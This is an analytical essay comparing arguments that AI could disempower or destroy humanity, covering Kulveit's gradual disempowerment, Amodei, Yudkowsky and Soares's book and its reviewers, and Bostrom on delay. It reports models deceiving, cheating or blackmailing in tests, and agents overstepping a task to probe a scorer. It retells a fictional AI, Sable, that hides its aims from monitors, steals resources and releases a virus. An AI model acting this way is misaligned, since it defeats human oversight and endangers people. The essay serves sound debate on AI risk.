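AI could remove that dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others to people, but AI may become a better substitute for human thinking in nearly everything. A company that required human supervision would then lose business to one that didn't. As people expected AI to do more, they would have less reason to train for skilled work, which would speed up the change. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to give its citizens a say in government.

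Pressures on one institution spread to the others, so the institutions may not correct one another. Voters could ask the government to protect their jobs, for instance, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers would use their money to influence both the government and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would become even richer.

People might not notice the loss at first. Suppose that people begin with all the income, and that their income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy, including AI systems trading with each other, grows by 10%. After 30 years people earn about 2.4 times as much, but their share of all income has fallen to about 14%. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford what they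 need to live.

This argument doesn't depend on AI systems having final goals of their own, and solving the alignment problem as Bostrom understood it would not be enough to prevent the outcome. A system could do exactly what its owner wanted, and the owner could still use it to replace workers because competitors were doing the same. Competition between companies and states drives the process. The claim that the result could be permanent is the part of the early case that remains.

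One difficulty with this argument is that citizens and governments could ask very capable AI systems, if those systems are loyal, where events are heading and how to prevent a bad outcome. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that anyone who resisted would lose out to those who did not. That is convincing for a single company, but less so for a government that can impose the same rules on every company in the country. Their answer is strongest for competition between governments.

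*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness in these gradual scenarios, which is that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a large assumption, because building AI requires factories, power stations, investment and political order. A society in which most people were losing their income and political voice might respond with unrest or strict limits on AI before the change was complete. Such an interruption could itself be a disaster, but a different one from the permanent loss of influence that the argument predicts.

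### A pessimism without a single goal

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people suddenly appears, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one that anyone else takes. The country represents AI systems running in a data centre, perhaps as early as 2027. He thinks it could probably take over the world if it chose to, so the important question is whether it would.

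Amodei rejects the view that AI will do only what people train it to do. He thinks it is no longer credible after so many tests in which models have deceived people, cheated or resorted to blackmail. He also rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. According to that argument, a model trained on many different tasks learns that power helps with all of them. It then treats the real world as one more task and tries to gain as much power as possible.

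Amodei objects that people who give the second answer mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says the argument rests on many hidden assumptions, and one of the most important is that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He argues that real models are psychologically much more complicated, and uses the persona account to explain why. Training can also teach a model how to do its work, so that it doesn't have to choose its methods only by whether they would achieve the goal.

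He then offers a version of the argument that he considers more moderate and more robust. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, particularly as models learn to do longer tasks, and some will be destructive. An intelligent, independent, persistent system that is hard to control could therefore threaten humanity, and the argument doesn't require knowing in advance exactly how it would go wrong.

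His examples differ from the paperclip maximiser. A model might read stories about AI rebellions and come to expect that it should rebel. It might decide that people deserve extinction because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat every other player. It might simply have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the mastermind's goals.

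This version fits the evidence on personas better than the early one, but it makes the risk hard to estimate. Amodei says that "some fraction" of the behaviours will be coherent and "some fraction" destructive, but he doesn't say how large either fraction is. If one copy in a million were dangerous, a country of 50 million would have 50 dangerous copies, and the others might well be able to contain them. But the copies would share their training, so a fault in one could easily be present in all of them. Amodei gives this as a reason not to rely on AI systems to keep each other in check, in a passage of the essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

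Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, calls the description of the older argument a straw man. He quotes a reply from Yudkowsky, who says that he used a machine with one goal only because it is easier to explain. A superintelligence might have a hundred goals and maximise something like:

U = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks + …

A machine that maximised a sum of several goals would have as much use for energy and factories as one whose only goal was making paperclips, so Yudkowsky thinks the number of goals makes no difference. He is right that having several goals doesn't make a machine safe, but it does matter what the goals are. If the sum gave enough weight to the welfare of living people, the machine might leave them alone. The machine is also still a maximiser, so the example answers Amodei's complaint about a single narrow goal but not his doubt that models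 pursue their goals so single-mindedly.

The deeper reply is that instrumental convergence depends on which plans work, whatever the psychology of the system making them. If taking over a power station would lead to more paperclips, a good enough search for ways to make paperclips will find that plan. Mowshowitz argues that power helps with any goal it doesn't directly conflict with, so even a system that tried to be virtuous or follow rules, rather than bring about the best results, would usually conclude that it should become more powerful. He expects the psychological complexity of today's models to fade as they improve, because he sees it as a way of coping with their limitations.

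A plan can be effective whatever one thinks of the mind that carries it out, but a system will act on that fact only if it considers such plans and is willing to adopt them. A programming agent could in theory improve its chances of finishing an app by first taking over the world. If training has taught it to think about code when asked for code, it may never look for such a plan, and may reject one it finds. The reply is therefore strongest for a system that searches very widely and chooses whatever scores highest. Developers still can't assume that their agents will stay within narrow limits, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face went well beyond their task to learn about a scorer.

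Amodei has a stake in the dispute because his company earns money by building the technology he is writing about, and it benefits if people think the danger is serious but manageable by careful developers. Much of his evidence about personas also comes from his own staff. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies reverse the burden of proof by demanding definitive evidence that their work will destroy the world before they will change course. These are reasons to check Amodei's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. His conclusion that AI could exterminate humanity is unlikely to help his company sell it, and he has watched many confident predictions about AI fail while building it.

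### The early premises in the new arguments

The table compares the rebuilt arguments with the six premises of the early case. "Keeps" includes premises that an author assumes without stating.

| Early premise | Christiano | Ngo and colleagues | Carlsmith | Kulveit and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible minds vary widely | Weakens: one reason among several to expect influence-seekers | Drops: relies on what training produces | Drops: relies on what developers can build and control | Drops | Weakens: models have many personas, mostly humanlike |
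| Intelligence does not fix goals | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops: the AI's own goals are not essential | Keeps |
| Human values are hard to convey | Keeps: what matters most is hard to measure | Keeps: human feedback rewards the wrong things | Weakens: the system only has to avoid seeking power over people | Weakens: the problem is what markets and states reward | Weakens: the problem is that training is unpredictable |
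| A capable agent pursues its goal coherently | Drops in the first story, weakens in the second | Weakens: training may produce wide-ranging goals | Weakens: the system only has to plan towards objectives | Drops | Weakens: only some behaviours will be coherent |
| Most goals make power useful | Drops in the first story, keeps in the second | Keeps | Keeps | Drops: competition does the work | Weakens: one possible cause among many |
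| The transition is fast and allows one attempt | Drops the speed, keeps a point of no return | Weakens: speed is one factor among several | Drops the speed, keeps permanent loss of control | Drops the speed, keeps permanent loss of influence | Weakens: progress is fast, but developers can learn from earlier models |

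## What Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue now, and whether changing arguments weaken the case

Other people did most of this rebuilding. Yudkowsky has kept his conclusion but changed his remedy. In 2010 he and his colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce a treaty against superintelligence, and hoped to make AI Friendly instead. Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. By 2025 he was calling for a treaty. Bostrom has meanwhile begun to calculate what would be lost by waiting to build superintelligence.

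### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their claim is narrower than the title. *IABIED Book Review* quotes it as applying to a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques", so it allows that people might one day build a safe one.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He reproduces a summary of its argument by Peter Wildeford, one of its reviewers, which runs roughly as follows:

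1. Machines will eventually surpass people at everything. Chess and Go programs did not stop at the human level.
2. Developers grow AI systems through training, without understanding how they work, and cannot choose their values.
3. Training for general competence gives a system goals of its own, which will not match human values. Greater intelligence will not correct them.
4. Almost any goals make power useful, and people are both competitors for resources and a threat, because they could switch the system off.
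5. People get only one chance, because failure would kill them.
6. Superintelligence built in this way will therefore almost certainly cause human extinction, whoever builds it.
7. Governments should halt large-scale AI development everywhere, or at least prepare to be able to.

The fourth and fifth steps come almost unchanged from the early case, and the third includes the orthogonality thesis. The main change is that the wrong goals now come from training, not from what programmers wrote down.

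The book's central comparison is with evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander retells its story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day and act delighted. If Mink happens to prefer artificial partners, it kills everyone and talks to other AIs. If strings of nonsense stimulate it more than conversation does, as opioids stimulate people more than ordinary pleasures do, it spends eternity reading nonsense. In the last version, it ends up preferring angry partners, for reasons nobody could have predicted. Mink would have behaved much the same during training in all four versions.

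Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, restates the argument without appealing to evolution in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that selecting for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that together produce good performance in training. He thinks today's models show such a mixture, and that companies suppress the symptoms without finding the causes, so a model that behaves well in English may misbehave when the user switches to Portuguese. On his account, as a system grows more capable, it will find options that its training never covered, and its drives will no longer combine to produce behavior people like.

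A mixture of competing drives is very different from an expected-utility maximiser, but the book seems to reintroduce the maximiser later. In a passage one reviewer quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not keep people alive and thriving, because that would not be the "most efficient way" to achieve its alien aims. This argument works only if the system insists on the most efficient way, which a person with many conflicting wishes seldom does. Bensinger gives a reason to expect unwelcome results from a system with competing drives, but the argument for extinction also requires the claim that the system will pursue its strange aims very thoroughly.

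The Hinternet accuses "enthusiasts" such as Yudkowsky and Soares of another inconsistency. It says they used to predict that AI would develop hostile intentions, and now insist that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions at all. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a chess program "wants" to win, and answer that this is between the reader and the dictionary. But the charge does not fit the early texts very well. The 2010 paper attributed the danger to indifference, not malice, and in 2012 Bostrom allowed for minds with nothing corresponding to a desire.

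The proposed treaty would ban further progress towards superintelligence, including research that makes training cheaper. International monitors would watch anyone who owned more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. Eight such chips cost around $240,000, whereas leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips. If nothing else worked, countries would enforce the ban with military strikes on data centres, even if the other side threatened nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades. They suggest that people might use the time to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced humans work on AI safety.

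### What the reviewers disputed

Several of the best-informed reviewers already thought AI might destroy humanity, and they mainly disputed how certain this is. Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, calls the book's first two parts the best explanation of the danger for a general audience, but says the book ignores crucial counterarguments and does not establish its thesis. Wildeford also found the central claims overconfident, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance of extinction at 95% to 99%, while his own estimate of doom is below 25%.

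Alexander mainly objects to the book's fictional scenario, in which a company runs a new model called Sable for 16 hours on all its chips, using a new technique that makes it much more intelligent. Sable works out how to think about forbidden subjects without its monitors noticing, and hides its new aims in the version the company releases to the public. Its copies steal money and computing power, then release a virus that gives people cancer, so that society has to rely on AI to find cures. Alexander thinks the new technique is there to justify a sudden change from a safe system to a dangerous one, which is what more moderate researchers doubt.

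Harms answers that the authors chose an AI that cannot improve itself much and becomes a true superintelligence only after people have lost control. Bensinger adds that they modelled Sable's jump on the recent performance of OpenAI's o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles. The story has no intelligence explosion, but it still relies on one company's system becoming dangerous within a day. Alexander's objection therefore holds for the story, even if the argument could work without such a sudden jump.

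Clara Collier thinks the argument needs a fast takeoff. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, she says that research on today's systems is useless and humanity has only one chance because of this sudden jump, yet the book hardly mentions it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

His colleagues explain why with two comparisons. Harms imagines an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect. Earlier space missions give them relevant experience, but a miss still kills everyone. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general will one day be able to seize power, and his loyalty before then is poor evidence of what he will do afterward. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2026 with his examples of projects that allow only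 one attempt.

The comparisons show that gradual progress does not remove the critical moment, though it may help people prepare for it. In a reply to Harms on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a commenter, apparently Collier, grants that the case may be plausible without a sudden jump, but sees no argument that it is certain. That seems right, because the two comparisons explain how people could fail but don't support a figure such as 95%.

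William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, raised a similar objection. He thinks the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In that period, people would first have to align or control a system slightly below their own level, then use it to help align or control one at their level, and so on. He also argues that today's models are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. Even a misaligned system might be safe if it were risk-averse and kept its promises, because it might prefer making a deal with people to trying to take over.

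Bensinger replies that taking control is not always the riskier choice for an AI, since people left in charge might build a rival to it. He expects weak AIs and people working together during a race to make almost no progress on alignment. In his view, an AI too limited to notice that its own goals conflict with human welfare is probably also too limited to solve the problem. He calls research on current systems insufficient, but not irrelevant. MacAskill answers that insufficiency is a matter of degree, and asks how anyone can be so confident that all the available measures together will fall short. He puts the risk of takeover at 1% to 10% and recommends trying many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

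They also disagree about which claim needs defending. Bensinger argues that even someone as optimistic about alignment as MacAskill should call for a halt, because nobody would put their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replies that the book does not argue for a 10% risk. A reader can accept that a 10% risk would justify drastic action and still think Yudkowsky and Soares have failed to show that extinction is almost certain.

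### Bostrom on the cost of delay

In his recent work, Bostrom pays much more attention to what people would lose without superintelligence. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes the technology goes well and asks what people would find worth doing once machines could do everything better. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he considers only the interests of people alive today. All of them will eventually die if nothing changes, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent ageing and disease. He therefore compares building one to a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

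A simple version of the calculation shows why this matters. Let R be the number of years someone can expect to live without superintelligence, L the number with a safe one, and p the chance that it kills everyone. Building it increases her life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × L > R

With invented values of 40 years for R and 1,000 for L, this is true for any p below 96%. By this measure she should accept a 95% risk of death, because a 5% chance of 1,000 years averages 50 years, which is more than 40. Few people would take that gamble, so the answer depends heavily on whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the next one. Bostrom also considers versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before.

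Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the technology safer. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so roughly 4% of those now alive would die during a five-year delay. If safety research cut the risk from 20% to 10% in that time, the delay would save more of those now alive than died during it, but another five years that cut the risk only from 10% to 8% would save fewer. Bostrom reaches a broadly similar result with more detailed models. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

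The result depends on leaving out future generations. For someone who counts every person who might ever live, removing two percentage points of extinction risk would be worth far more than five years.

Both men still think a badly made superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2003 Bostrom already wanted people to develop superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, and his 2026 paper takes a similar position. Yudkowsky now wants to stop development for decades, because he doesn't expect a short pause to make current methods safe. They therefore disagree mainly about how much safer a few years of work could make superintelligence, and about how much weight to give the people who would die during a delay.

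### Changed minds, new people or misreadings

In 2019 Richard Ngo listed the arguments then in use for working on AI safety and noticed that they had multiplied. He thought this counted against them, because people who keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change may be justifying something they already believe, especially if the belief is important in their social group. By then, researchers worried less about self-improving machines and more about what happens as developers scale up existing methods. They also paid more attention to goals that arise inside trained systems, and some had criticised the claim that advanced AI must be a maximiser.

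Ngo offered three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- *New people.* The first proponents still believed their original arguments, but these had attracted newcomers who disagreed with them and developed others.
- *Changed minds.* Some of the first proponents no longer believed what they had written.
- *Misreading or emphasis.* Readers had misunderstood the first proponents, or the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others.

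He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and doubted that any one explanation accounted for most of the change.

One participant in the early discussions replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been there from the start, but nobody had written them up clearly. For example, he said people had wanted a single dominant AI partly because they feared that competition between many AIs would end badly. Another commenter thought the emphasis had shifted because narrow AI kept succeeding. If developers could build all the parts of a dangerous system themselves, the argument no longer depended on a machine that built the rest of itself.

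A year later, answering readers' questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalled that around 2017 many people in his circle thought the risk was very high and that human-level AI would arrive suddenly. Some wondered whether there was still time to finish a doctorate in machine learning. Within three years, he thought, people had become noticeably less alarmed. New evidence could not fully explain the change, because people could have made many of the arguments for gradual progress ten years earlier, and some had. He suspected that something had gone wrong in how the group reasoned but didn't know what.

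An apparent colleague at his institute recalled instead that hardly anyone he knew had changed their mind. By his account, the balance of opinion had shifted mostly because younger researchers had arrived who knew more about machine learning and tended to agree with Christiano. Rohin Shah corrected part of this account, saying that he and several others had chosen their research because they disagreed with MIRI's approach, and had no background in machine learning at the time.

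At least one prominent person, Karnofsky, had moved the other way. He had proposed "tool AI" in 2012, but in September 2016 he wrote that he now took the risk more seriously, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran, changed its priorities as well.

Both sides also misread each other. A critic who recorded 80 minutes of replies to Garfinkel said that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. In 2025 Bensinger took MacAskill to be asking governments to stand back and let companies race. MacAskill denied this, and Bensinger conceded that he had been too confident in his reading.

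### What to infer from the change

Bayes' rule helps to separate the two ways in which a change of arguments could matter. Let E be the fact that people replaced their arguments but kept their conclusion. Then:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(E | danger is real) / P(E | danger is not real)

Suppose someone thinks the danger is as likely to be real as imaginary. If people would replace their arguments 90% of the time when the danger is imaginary and 60% when it is real, seeing them do so lowers her probability that it is real from 50% to 40%. If the figures are 90% and 85%, her probability falls only to about 49%. One participant in Ngo's discussion argued similarly, without numbers, that researchers who study a real danger also revise their arguments. He thought the changes were no greater than he would expect from such researchers.

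Ngo answered that someone who thought the early arguments were superb, and then finds that they were only very good, has less support for the conclusion than she thought, whatever the reason for the change. New arguments can restore that support, but only to the extent that they are independent of the old ones. Several of the rebuilt arguments still depend on instrumental convergence, for example, so a weakness in that idea would affect all of those.

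The charge of motivated reasoning depends on the conclusion having stayed the same, and for many people it did not. Christiano, Carlsmith, Garfinkel and MacAskill dropped the idea of a sudden jump in AI capability or relied on it less, and none of them treats disaster as nearly certain. They still think the danger deserves serious work, which a risk of a few per cent is enough to justify. This is roughly what one would expect of people who adjusted their beliefs as the arguments weakened.

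The charge is more serious for Yudkowsky. Collier observes that the book uses the opacity of trained networks as evidence that AI will have alien values, although Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI deliberately. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because the authors cite current systems when those systems support their case and rely on pure theory when they don't. The book's chapter on why AI would kill people answers five objections, all of which were already familiar in 2008.

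Collier's history is a little too simple. In 2006 and 2008 Yudkowsky also wrote about machines that learn from examples, in his dispute with Hibbard and in the story of the tanks, and he warned that builders who don't understand their systems can't trust them. That part of his case fits today's technology better than it did the technology of the time. But Collier is right that he is as confident as before, despite very different assumptions about how AI works. His dispute with Barnett over language models that understand human values is similar. Even if Yudkowsky never predicted that AI would lack this understanding, a difficulty he had emphasised became smaller, and he did not become more hopeful.

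Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics of their work have no standard argument or single text for them to answer. This makes the critics' position harder to refute, since a proponent who loses one argument can turn to another, but it doesn't show that the arguments are bad. Doctors have many separate reasons for advising people not to smoke, and would still give that advice if one of the reasons turned out to be wrong.

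The more favourable view is that the early arguments were rough versions of a sound idea. Garfinkel no longer finds the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still considers AI safety a high priority. Asked whether the old arguments had a sound core, he suggested that if people create systems that are more powerful than they are and have different goals, they will be unable to stop the systems from doing things people don't want. He added that it might be hard to rule out subtle but important differences in goals. He was not sure that anyone could make this intuition rigorous, but he expected to keep thinking there was something in it even if the newer arguments also failed.

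The person who had asked him went further. He thought that orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventual rapid progress are all true, and that every argument for AI risk needs them. He thought the early authors' only mistake was to treat an outline as the whole argument, as the founders of a new science might. Garfinkel agreed about the first two, but said they come nowhere near establishing a high risk, although many writers had presented them as if they almost did. He did not accept the third, because economists don't know whether growth will become much faster, and the early authors had also expected the change to be sudden and concentrated in one place. If that expectation was wrong, the early case had a false premise as well as missing ones.

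The comparison with a young science depends on what the early ideas led to. Vague ideas deserve some credit if they lead to predictions that could have failed. Goal misgeneralisation did this, since the agent in CoinRun could have followed the coin when researchers moved it. The prediction that an AI would pursue one arbitrary goal without limit has had no comparable success so far.

### Who knows the arguments

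If people believe in the danger because of their social group, it helps to know what experts outside the group think. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He asked how well they knew various terms and how much they agreed with nine statements.

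Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low. By comparison, 33% had no real familiarity with the alignment problem, and 2% had none with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Still, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many accepted the idea without knowing its name.

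Field found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected it to become an agent that people might be unable to control. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Experts who knew the safety terms were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

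The data give this only weak support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Field tested the effect of information more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, and opinions barely changed. A short passage is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to think that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments.

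Insiders have also doubted the group's judgement. Garfinkel thought its members had deferred to each other too much and underestimated how uncertain the prominent ones were. His apparent colleague described people in 2016 and 2017 poring over cryptic remarks that had reached them third-hand from some supposed authority. For a while they were excited that "people at OpenAI" expected human-level AI soon, though nobody seemed to know which people or how soon. He had also shared an office for months with researchers whose views he thought badly wrong, without ever discussing those views with them. These are two people's memories of a small community, but they suggest that agreement within it was weaker evidence than it looked, because many who agreed had not examined the arguments for themselves.
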